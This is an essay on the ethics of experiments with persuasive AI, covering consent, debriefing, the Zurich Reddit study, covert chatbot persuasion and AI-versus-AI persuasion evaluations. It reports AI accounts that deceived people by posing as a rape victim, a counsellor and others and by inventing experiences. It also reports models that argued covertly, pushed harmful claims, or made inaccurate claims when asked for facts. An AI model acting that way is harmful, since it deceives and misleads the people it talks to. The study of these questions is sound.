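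> You will discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI system that we have instructed to change your mind. It will argue either that the theory is true or that it is false, and it may lie or invent evidence. We will tell you which side it was arguing only after the conversation. Some people become much more confident in a false theory during these conversations. Afterwards we will correct the false claims, but the correction may not remove all of their influence. You can refuse to take part, or stop at any time and go straight to the correction.

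The statement about lasting influence is necessary because authorised deception depends on an honest account of the risks. If researchers expect some false belief to survive the debriefing, a person who agrees to be deceived without knowing this has not consented to the likely consequences.

This form would probably make people harder to persuade. The chatbot was persuasive despite the weaker warning, but without an unwarned group, we can't tell how much that warning reduced the effect. Some reduction would be acceptable for some purposes, because a chatbot that can persuade people who know it may be lying can probably persuade people who don't. But a small effect would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that the chatbot was unpersuasive or that the warning worked.

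Even specific consent covers only the person who gives it. A participant can waive her own right not to be deceived, but not that of a friend to whom she repeats the chatbot's claims. Researchers also cannot use authorised deception on people who do not know they are taking part in an experiment.

### When the truth would hurt

Researchers sometimes argue for leaving out the debriefing to spare participants distress. Um mentions someone who thinks a study measures her cognitive ability when it really measures her tendency to behave dishonestly. If nobody tells her, she may go home content. Radford University's *Guidance Deception in Research* likewise says debriefing may be inappropriate if it could do more harm than the deception.

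Sommers and Miller, whose list of the purposes of debriefing Um quotes, are stricter. They consider several reasons for not debriefing participants, including that the truth may distress them, that they may reveal it to future participants, and that researchers may have no practicable way to reach them. They conclude that it is acceptable to skip debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having taken part. Possible distress is therefore not enough by itself.

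Evidence that debriefing causes serious distress is also limited. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* reports a randomised trial whose researchers had worried that debriefing might harm people by revealing a violation of their rights they had not known about. They found no evidence of such harm, but could not assume anything about participants who had not read the debriefing.

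Not telling participants the truth is especially hard to defend when the false belief concerns the world outside the study. A participant who never learns that researchers were observing her honesty is spared an unpleasant fact about the study, but if she never learns that a vaccine story was invented, she keeps believing it and may act on it. Sommers and Miller's conditions require researchers to correct a false claim about a vaccine because it is not innocuous.

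Researchers may still be able to leave out something hurtful when they debrief participants. Suppose they chose participants whose answers to an earlier questionnaire suggested they were gullible. The researchers can explain which story was false, who invented it and why, without volunteering how they chose the participants. But if a participant asks how they chose her, they should not make up an answer.

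### Consent after debriefing

After the debriefing, many researchers ask participants for permission to keep using their data. Northern Illinois University's *Research Deception Guidelines* describe the chance to withdraw data as a way to compensate for the missing consent at the start, because participants can decide in retrospect whether to contribute to deceptive research.

Letting people withdraw their data after debriefing does give them control over whether their answers are used. This matters because, as Wendler points out, deception about a study's purpose can lead people to contribute to a goal they reject, perhaps for moral or religious reasons. Someone who objects to research on persuasive chatbots can keep her answers out of it, provided that the researchers ask before they analyse the data and actually delete hers. She should keep her payment if she refuses, so that her choice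 is free. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* observes that people who close the browser early lose both the full debriefing and the option to withdraw.

Renewed consent can't undo the deception or restore the chance to decline. A participant's agreement afterward also doesn't show that she would have agreed in advance. In the vaccine-headline experiments, hardly anyone refused consent after the debriefing, but by then the participants had already done the work and seen the false headline, so refusing would have gained them little.

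Researchers can instead ask other people beforehand. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes a technique called assumed consent, in which researchers give a full account of the experiment to potential participants who will not go through it. This helps the investigator anticipate harmful after-effects. If most of these people would refuse to take part, the researchers have a strong reason to change the design. But Um would object to treating their agreement as a substitute for the participant's own. A researcher who relies on what most people would accept has still not asked the participant, who is entitled to refuse for reasons that others find unreasonable.

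Consent after a debriefing is also informed only if the debriefing worked. A participant who still thinks the app's programmers came from Cambridge Analytica may readily sign a form letting the researchers keep her data, but her consent is not informed, because she does not believe the study misled her. Researchers can identify such participants by asking what they now believe before asking for consent.

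## What happens when AI persuaders are tested on people who do not know it?

A debriefing only works if researchers can find the people they deceived. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their knowledge or consent. The team could identify some of them by their usernames, but not those who only read the comments.

### The Zurich experiment

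The team used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta". According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions and wrote 16 possible replies. A language model then judged the replies in a knockout tournament, and the system posted the winner under an ordinary-looking account after a delay of at least ten minutes.

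| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from past posts | 18.0% |
| Community-aligned | The post, and training on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | – | 2.7% |

If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 70 people awarded a delta to an AI account. The AI's advantage over human users is less impressive than it looks, because the human baseline includes every direct reply, however hasty, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when the discussion went badly, the reported rates could be too high.

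The comments also contained false claims about who was writing. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 of them. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and in 65 per cent it appealed to first-hand experience it could not have had.

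The experiment did not need these false identities. The AI could lie about itself in all three conditions, which differed in the information it had about the poster and how it had been trained to write, so the results can't show whether the lies made it more persuasive. The researchers say they checked that every comment was harmless before posting it, so they evidently did not count a false claim to be a rape victim as a harm.

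### The defence and the response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Someone who read one of the first comments in November went about five months without a correction.

In the explanation that the moderators published, the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify this, and that revealing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". According to the extended abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university later told journalists that the committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, so the team could proceed without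 following it.

The moderators objected that the researchers had never asked them and had manipulated members instead of observing them. They contrasted this with a study by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch, the university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that it had no power to stop the researchers from publishing. It also said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal.

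The part of the reply that the moderators quoted does not mention that people might have left with false beliefs. Someone who got a false belief about how abuse victims usually behave from an invented trauma counsellor might not be upset, but could still treat a real victim badly because of it.

Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to Jaidka and Ahmed, all the accounts were banned and the preprint was taken down. The university said that the researchers had chosen not to publish their results. Jaidka and Ahmed's June 2026 paper shows that the comments have still become research material. But the archive of comments does not record which condition or model produced each one, so other researchers cannot use it to check the main comparison.

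### Would telling people have ruined the study?

The claim that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible could mean that people respond differently when they know they are arguing with an AI, which would make the results less realistic. It could also mean that the moderators would have removed the comments. Given the forum's rules, they very likely would have. That suggests the community would have refused permission, but it doesn't justify failing to ask.

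The evidence on whether warning people weakens AI persuasion is mixed. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. The estimated difference was 1.8 points on a 100-point scale and could easily have been due to chance. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that steered people towards sponsored products. About 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored product, compared with 55.5 per cent when the products were labelled and people were warned in advance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

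*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the opposite, that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card with the chatbot's exact instructions, which is much harder to ignore than a label. The researchers also selected most of their 60 British policy issues because earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive on them, so there was more persuasion for disclosure to reduce. Perhaps warnings do little unless they are specific, as with warnings about the continued influence effect.

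Even if disclosure does change the results, researchers can hide whether a speaker is human from people who have agreed to be studied. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed British policies or charitable giving with a partner who might be human or AI. The researchers did not tell them which, but all participants had given informed consent and an Oxford ethics committee had approved the research. The researchers withheld a fact without asserting a false one, and even the economists' rule treats these differently. That distinction could not justify the Zurich accounts once they claimed to be particular kinds of people.

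### Debriefing people who cannot be reached

Researchers running an ordinary online study have a list of the people who started it, but on a public forum they have only the usernames of people who wrote something.

| Who may hold the false belief | Can researchers identify them? | How a correction could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| The person whose post the AI answered | Yes, by username | Private message |
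| Others who wrote in the same discussion | Yes, though they may not have read the AI's comment | Private message |
| People who only read the discussion | No | A notice beside the comment or on the forum |
| People who heard the claim from a reader | No | None that researchers control |

The Zurich team could have debriefed the people whose opinions it was trying to change by writing to every poster whose account still existed. For silent readers, the best available correction is probably a notice attached to each false comment, but few people return to old discussions and would see it. A general announcement on the forum reaches only those who still visit.

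As with drop-outs from an online study, the people a notice never reaches limit what it can achieve overall:

*share of the average effect that remains = 1 − (share of people reached × share of the effect removed in those people)*

If the comments affected all readers equally, and a notice reached a third of them and halved the effect in those readers, five sixths of the original average effect would remain. Nobody can do this calculation for the Zurich experiment because nobody knows how many people read the comments. The team also could not have measured any remaining effect in readers who did not comment, because it could not ask them anything.

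After a debriefing, people may also keep the conclusions they drew from false content, as they did in the firefighter experiments. Suppose someone reads a comment supposedly written by a Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter, and concludes that many Black people share his view. Telling her that the man was invented removes her evidence, but it doesn't tell her what Black people actually think of the movement. By then she may also have remembered a real acquaintance who said something similar.

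A notice can also create new false beliefs. Members who learn that some survivors on the forum were AI may start to doubt the real ones. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell research lab that studies online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The moderators reduced this risk by listing the accounts involved, so members could check whether a particular person was real. As in the theft experiment, specifying what was false probably matters, because a warning that some unspecified comments were fake would have cast doubt on all of them.

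The debriefing also served its other purposes poorly. The researchers asked the moderators not to name them, so the people they had deceived could not easily hold them to account. Individuals had no procedure for withdrawing their data. The nearest thing to a withdrawal was the moderators' request to block publication, which the university said it had no power to do.

Researchers studying a forum like this could ask the moderators to announce months ahead that a study would take place and that some comments might come from an AI system. Members could then opt out or stay away. This would be a weaker, collective form of authorised deception, because people who missed the announcement would not have agreed to anything. Banning the AI from claiming any identity or experience would help more, because people who never see a correction would be left with fewer false beliefs.

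### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion in people he could identify. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

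| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin. The covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it would be far smaller than the overt effect either way.

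Covert arguments may still persuade people who hear them, despite the small effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect includes people who rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot and so would have received few of its arguments. Everyone in the overt group who had the conversation received the message. Their conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect may have been fresh when Kalla measured it.

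This distinction also helps reconcile the result with the high success rates on Reddit. Posters there had asked strangers to change their minds, so most probably read the replies, and they were probably more open to persuasion than the average chatbot user. The measures also differ, since posters can award a delta for a good point that leaves most of their opinion unchanged.

Kalla's abstract gives no details of consent, debriefing or ethics approval, and judging the experiment's ethics would require them. People who agree to use a chatbot for research have not thereby agreed to let it argue covertly against their politics. But the design at least makes a proper debriefing possible, because researchers running such a study know who took part and can record what the chatbot told each person.

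In two studies, researchers debriefed the participants they had recruited. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people took advice from a chatbot with a hidden incentive. The researchers asked them what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve, then revealed its incentive and its instruction to manipulate them, and measured their opinions and trust in AI again. In the sponsored-product study, researchers told participants which products the chatbot had promoted, then let them reconsider whether to keep the product they chose or take cash. Letting people reverse a decision is useful even when a debriefing doesn't fully correct the false belief.

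### Do researchers need unwitting subjects?

The Zurich team justified its experiment partly by arguing that paid participants know researchers are watching them, so laboratory results may not hold in ordinary life. Kalla's result supports part of this argument, because a researcher who had run only the overt conversation and applied its result to everyday chatbot use would have overestimated the effect about tenfold. Kalla similarly concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* also reports that Chen and colleagues, in earlier work, found it hard to get large numbers of people to engage with political chatbots at all.

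However, Kalla got his result from people he had recruited. The experiment was more realistic because they used the chatbot for eight weeks and it did not bring up politics unprompted. Researchers can include both features in studies of people who have agreed to take part, and even of people who have agreed that the chatbot may mislead them, although that warning might make them more watchful.

Some questions may still require people who do not know that they are in a study. Chatbot users expect to be talking to an AI, so we can learn little from Kalla's experiment about how people respond to a supposed human stranger on a forum, or whether other members notice the deception. The Zurich team reports that during its four months of posting, no user raised the suspicion that AI was involved. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies does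 not carry over to the real world, partly because nobody has found evidence of it there. The Zurich finding weakens that argument, because successful covert persuasion would leave little evidence.

Researchers could learn some of this without deceiving anyone new. They could study covert campaigns that platforms have already discovered, or run a private forum for recruited members who know that some of the others may be machines. Neither would reproduce r/ChangeMyView exactly. But if researchers experiment on the real forum, many of the people they mislead will never hear the truth, so they cannot rely on debriefing to justify the experiment.

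## Can harmless invented facts replace real misinformation?

A debriefing may never reach some of the people researchers misled, and those it does reach may keep part of the false belief. Neither failure matters much if the belief is harmless. Researchers studying how AI-written text changes minds could therefore use made-up statements about a fictional place instead of vaccine rumours.

### What makes an invented fact harmless

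An invented fact is harmless if it meets four conditions:

1. It concerns nothing real, meaning no actual person, place, organisation, product or event.
2. It guides no decision that anyone is likely to make.
3. It resembles no real claim, so believing it lends no support to a rumour already in circulation.
4. It matters little if remembered, even if someone keeps it for years, forgets where she read it and repeats it to friends.

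The table applies these conditions to four examples. The island, the herb and the country in the first three are made up.

| Example | Nothing real? | Guides no decision? | Resembles no real claim? | Matters little if remembered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry to the island of Tessovay is green | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tea made from brennet, a mountain herb, brings down a fever | Yes | No | No | No |
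| A small country's government hid deaths from a new vaccine | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| The contact-tracing story from the Irish study | No | No | No | No |

Inventing the subject of a claim is not enough to make it safe. Nobody can buy brennet tea, but a parent who read that it brings down fevers may later remember only that some herbal tea does, and try a real one on a sick child before calling a doctor.

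The problem with the vaccine example is less obvious. It gives the reader no false belief about any real vaccine, but it gives her a vivid story of a government hiding deaths, and she may think of it when she next hears a real rumour. The firefighter experiments had this problem, because the invented cases led students to conclusions about a real job. *Inferring facts from fiction* similarly reports that reading incorrect information in a story affects people's memory for related information.

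Researchers therefore have to consider what people might infer from an invented fact as well as the fact itself. They could ask a few people outside the study what else they would expect to be true if the fact were true, and discard the fact if the answers mention medicine, money or politics. They should also search for every invented name in case it belongs to something real.

### What people learn from stories

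People pick up claims from a story even when nobody argues for them. In three experiments, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003, *Learning Facts From Fiction*) had people read short stories containing true and false statements about the world and then take a general knowledge test. Reading a false statement made people more likely to give it as an answer, and reading the stories repeatedly increased the effect.

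Participants knew that they were using the stories to answer. But reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a false fact that people rarely produced without reading it. Telling participants to disregard the story will not make them discard something they think they already knew, which is another reason for a debriefing to name each falsehood.

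Stories can also shift opinions. In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis, 1997), students read stories containing weak, unsupported assertions. The stories changed their beliefs significantly when the setting was another university but not when it was their own, perhaps because a familiar setting made them read more critically. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three exact replications. Students again became more willing to accept what the characters said, but a familiar setting did not protect them.

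Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether such beliefs last. They gave 58 people in Cologne one of two versions of a 19-page story about a kidnapping. In each version, the characters make 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false, and the claims that are true in one version are false in the other. Another 23 people read a story without these claims. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about the same facts straight after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

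People who had read false claims in a story agreed with the truth less than the comparison group did, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.61 points two weeks later. Reading true claims made no significant difference at either time. Appel and Richter call this growing influence of the false claims a sleeper effect. They attribute it to readers remembering what a story said for longer than they remember that it was only a story.

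The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the evidence that it lasted. The standard error of each figure is 0.13, so the increase of 0.27 points could easily be due to chance. Appel and Richter's significant result combines this increase with a slight movement in the opposite direction for true claims. But even if the belief only persisted for two weeks, that would be a reason to test debriefings after a delay, because a person who can forget that a claim came from a novel can presumably also forget that a researcher corrected it.

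All of these experiments planted claims about the real world. Marsh and colleagues used general knowledge, and a false belief about an ocean or a capital city usually does little damage, but other claims could do more. Appel and Richter's story included the false claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. They adapted the story from earlier experiments in which characters claimed, for example, that most forms of mental illness are contagious and that brushing is bad for the teeth. Participants went home after the first session and received the debriefing two weeks later. The article reports no measurement of their beliefs after the debriefing.

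### When the false belief is about a text

Some chatbot experiments induce false beliefs about something the participant has just read or watched. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an AI-written summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The AI system either kept to the facts or mixed in false claims.

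Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the test that followed. The 36 people in each of the five groups answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points had, and five were misinformation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and recognised the fewest true points. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest conditions.

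The effect of the misleading summary is less certain. According to the study's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Someone who wrongly remembers a sentence in an article has a false belief about the article. That would be harmless if the article described Tessovay, but the real articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and people usually believe what they think they read in a factual article. An anonymous blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, quotes a line it attributes to the chatbot, about rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. If the quotation is accurate, that claim meets none of the four conditions.

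Pataranutaporn makes the same point about deliberate disinformation in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. He explains that a propagandist who could convince people they had once read something on a newspaper's website would not need to fake the site.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) comes closer to meeting the conditions. Two hundred people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question implied that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had arrived on foot. People interviewed by a generative chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories straight afterwards as people who answered the same kind of questions in a survey, and over three times as many as the control group. A participant who still believes the robbers came by car has no decision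 to make that depends on it, although the same mistake by a witness to a real robbery could matter a great deal.

### A worked design

The following design uses only invented facts. It borrows the paired versions from Appel and Richter and adds the comparison groups that most debriefing studies lack.

1. The researchers write twelve facts about Tessovay, each in two versions. The ferry is green or yellow, and the school has two teachers or three. They check every version against the four conditions.
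2. An AI system writes a short portrait of the island with a gap for each fact. The researchers make sure that it has not added any claims about real things.
3. The consent form warns participants that some of what they read may be invented and promises an explanation at the end.
4. Four hundred people read the portrait as a true account. For each reader and each fact, a computer chooses the version at random. Another 200 people read a true article about something else.
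5. Straight afterwards, each reader answers questions about six of the facts, chosen at random.
6. A random half of the readers then receive a debriefing. It explains that Tessovay does not exist, lists the twelve facts as they appeared in that reader's story and reveals that a computer chose each version by chance.
7. Two weeks later, all 600 people answer questions about all twelve facts. Everyone then receives a full debriefing.

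Readers have to believe the portrait is a true account. If they knew it was fiction, choosing "green" would show only that they remembered the story. Researchers who plant a claim about exercise can ask what people believe about real exercise, but there is no real Tessovay to ask about. The design therefore still deceives people, and Um's objection that deception wrongs them applies even though the belief is harmless. The warning in the consent form partly addresses that objection.

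The warning may not weaken the experiment much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), telling students beforehand that stories can contain errors did not reduce their reliance on the false information. Neither did making the stories easier to read, which should have left students more attention for spotting errors. However, those students knew that they were reading fiction. A warning that an apparently factual portrait may be partly invented could make readers more suspicious.

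For the first test, participants choose between the two versions of each fact. The effect of the story is:

*effect = share choosing "green" among people who read "green" − share choosing "green" among people who read "yellow"*

Suppose that 62 per cent of the people who read "green" choose it, compared with 38 per cent of those who read "yellow". (These figures are invented, as are the others for this design.) The effect is:

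*62% − 38% = 24 percentage points*

The subtraction removes any general preference for one answer. If most people think of ferries as green, the shares might be 71 and 47 per cent, and the difference would still be 24 points. On a simple model, a share *s* of readers take their answer from the story, and a share *g* of the rest choose "green" by guessing, whichever version they read. The calculation is then:

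*[s + (1 − s)g] − (1 − s)g = s*

So if the model is right, 24 per cent of readers took their answer from the story.

Comparing readers of two opposite versions gives a larger difference than comparing readers of one version with people who never saw the fact. If the never-exposed group splits evenly between green and yellow, each version moved its readers by only 12 points. The 24-point figure is therefore not directly comparable with effects measured against a placebo group, such as those in the vaccine experiment.

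Using several facts also makes the estimate more precise. With 400 readers, the estimated effect of a single fact has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Averaging over six facts per reader reduces the margin to about 4 points, or somewhat more if some readers absorb far more than others.

The first session tests only six facts because asking about a fact can strengthen its later effect. Marsh and colleagues found that, after a week, their stories had the most influence for facts they had already tested. The other six facts show how the effect changes over two weeks without an earlier test. If the 24-point effect has grown for these facts among readers who were not debriefed, that would be a sleeper effect.

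Choosing between versions is a poor measure of whether a debriefing worked. A reader who learns that the ferry isn't green might reasonably switch to yellow, and one who fully accepts that there is no ferry might still choose green because she remembers it from the story. At two weeks, participants should therefore also report whether they believe the statement they have chosen. The results for the six facts not tested earlier might look like this:

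| Group | Chose the story's version and believed it |
|---|---|
| Read the story, no debriefing yet | 35% |
| Read the story, then debriefed | 19% |
| Never read the story | 15% |

The figure for people who never read the story is the average share who chose and believed a given version. Without a debriefing, the story raised belief by 20 points. After debriefing, the remaining effect was 4 points (19 − 15), a fifth of the original.

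With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for that residual effect would be at least 3 points, and probably more because someone who rejects one fact after the debriefing is likely to reject them all. Measuring the effect well might take several thousand participants. Using vaccine rumours in a study that large would put many more people at risk, but an invented fact about a green ferry would do them no harm.

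For the same reason, the researchers can leave half of their readers uncorrected for two weeks. They need this group to separate the effect of the debriefing from ordinary forgetting, but the delay would be hard to justify if the readers had been led to believe that a safe vaccine was dangerous. People who drop out before the final debriefing are also less of a worry, although the researchers still owe them an explanation.

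### What invented facts leave out

Participants start the study with no opinion about an invented subject such as Tessovay. People who read about a vaccine or an election usually have prior beliefs, and often a political identity that makes some claims welcome and others offensive. Persuasion and correction may both work differently when neither prior beliefs nor political identity is involved.

Existing knowledge may protect people from false information less than one would expect. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people read stories containing errors and then repeated those errors in a general knowledge test, even though they had earlier answered the same questions correctly, in some cases with the highest level of confidence. The errors had as much effect on facts people had known as on those they hadn't. *Writing's power to deceive*, in The Conversation, describes a similar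 experiment that asked which ocean is the largest. If prior knowledge gives so little protection, people may absorb an invented fact about Tessovay much as they would a false one about the Pacific.

But someone can know which ocean is the largest without caring about it. People who strongly support vaccination may look for flaws in a story that attacks vaccines, while people who distrust vaccines may accept it readily and remember it as further proof. Harmless invented facts provoke neither reaction, so it is hard to predict whether tests that use them will overstate or understate how persuasive an AI is on a real issue.

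Clayton and colleagues found that non-political myths were easier to correct than political ones, and invented facts are probably easier to correct too. A debriefing that removes belief in an invented fact about a green ferry could therefore still fail with a vaccine rumour.

A failure would be more informative. If people still believe in the ferry after the researchers admit inventing the island, the same wording is unlikely to do better against a rumour that people want to believe. Researchers could use harmless invented facts to reject weak debriefings before trying the best ones on a more serious subject. They would have to check that participants had read the debriefing, because people who would closely read a correction about their health may skim one about a ferry.

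Most harmless facts also don't explain anything, unlike the false claim in the warehouse-fire experiments. The researchers could write half of the twelve facts so that they give the cause of an event. For example, the island's school might have closed because its roof collapsed or because its last teacher retired. After the debriefing, the researchers could ask an open-ended question about why families left the island. The answers would show whether readers still relied on the invented cause, even if they no longer said they believed it.

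Adding political identity while keeping the invented facts harmless is much harder. Researchers could invent two political parties for Tessovay, but if readers recognise one as their own, a scandal about it starts to resemble real claims, and otherwise they have no loyalty for the scandal to threaten. Google DeepMind's fictional fund is an attempt at a compromise, since it involves a decision but no real product.

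It is also uncertain how well results from fiction apply to text that people take to be true. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) notes that psychologists have no unified theory of how people process fiction differently from fact. The story format may matter less. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared stories with other kinds of message. Stories influenced attitudes and intentions more, immediately and after a delay, but the two formats did not differ in their effect on beliefs. The researchers could therefore replace the portrait of Tessovay with a plain encyclopedia entry and probably get similar results.

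Invented facts are well suited to questions about method, such as whether a debriefing should name each falsehood, how long the debriefing's effect lasts, or whether a conversation creates more false beliefs than a page of text. They cannot show how much a particular rumour reduces vaccination, because that depends on what people already think about vaccines.

### Evaluations without a human audience

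Researchers can also avoid planting false beliefs in people by having one AI system argue with another. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduce the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation in *It's the Thought that Counts* to measure whether a model tries to persuade. They chose this approach partly because experiments on people are ethically difficult or impossible for the most harmful topics, and they cite the Reddit experiment as a warning.

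The evaluation covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model classifies each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals. The main results come from three rounds of conversation.

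In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. The tests produced this useful finding about the model's safeguards without exposing any participant to the arguments.

The classifications are fairly reliable. On a sample of messages, the judging model agreed with the majority of three human researchers 84 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the time on plainly harmful topics. But it could not grade how hard a model was trying to persuade. When Kowal and colleagues asked it to use a 100-point scale, its ratings were hardly better than chance and clustered on particular numbers, such as 85. For harmless facts, even the human researchers barely agreed with one another about which messages were attempts to persuade, perhaps because stating a fact looks much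 the same as arguing for it. An evaluation that used only harmless invented facts, such as the colour of a ferry, would have this difficulty throughout.

The evaluation does not measure whether anyone is persuaded. Kowal and colleagues built software that can prompt the simulated user to update its belief, but they report no results from this and note that researchers widely dispute whether language models represent human thinking adequately. How often a model attempts persuasion does not show how effective or dangerous its attempts are.

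Other teams do report persuading simulated listeners, but their results depend heavily on how they simulate and judge the conversations. In *MA²P* (2026), a model can count a conversation as successful if the listener wants to learn more, or if the model rates itself as persuaded when it takes the listener's role. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) uses a stricter standard in some tests, requiring clear acceptance, a commitment or a willingness to act. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), researchers first told their simulated listeners to resist persuasion, but dropped the instruction because the replies were biased and repetitive. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often real people would change their minds.

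Simulated listeners can't replace people in research on debriefing, because the research is about what remains in human memory after a correction, but they can reduce the number of people researchers need to mislead. A team could use them to find out which models will argue for a false claim at all, and drop those that refuse. It could then test the remaining models on people, using invented facts about Tessovay, and turn to a real subject only if the answer depends on what people already believe.

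## What is gained and lost by limiting AI persuaders to true or contested claims?

Some questions about persuasion depend on what people already believe, so researchers cannot answer them using an invented topic, such as an imaginary island. For these questions, they can use a real topic and lower the risk to participants by restricting what the AI persuader may do. An instruction to "stick to the truth" could mean any of three restrictions, and a study can follow one while breaking the others.

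| Restriction on | The persuader may | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Argue only for claims that are true or reasonably contested | Arguing that Britain should build more nuclear power stations | Made-up figures about their cost |
| The statements (a truth constraint) | Use only accurate statements | Arguing that a safe vaccine is dangerous, using only real reports of illness | A false conclusion |
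| The direction | Move people only towards the better-supported view | Arguing that the Moon landings happened | An invented quotation from an astronaut |

A claim is reasonably contested if informed people disagree about it and the evidence does not settle it. Allowing AI persuaders to argue only for the better-supported side is stricter than limiting them to true or contested claims, because it excludes contested questions, where neither side is clearly better supported.

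### Contested topics and false claims

Choosing contested topics does not keep falsehoods out of the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults took part in experiments where language models tried to persuade participants to adopt particular positions on 707 political issues, such as housing and immigration. The researchers balanced liberal and conservative positions across the issues.

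They compared eight ways of instructing the models. Asking for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence was the most persuasive, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But asking for facts made some models less accurate. An automated fact-check rated 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

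When asked for facts, GPT-4o also made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. A participant would therefore have heard roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. A review board could easily miss this, since the conclusions were ordinary political opinions and the researchers had asked for high-quality facts.

Participants are unlikely to filter out the false claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested persuasion on ten British policy positions. Its AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate and accurate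 claims were equally strongly associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

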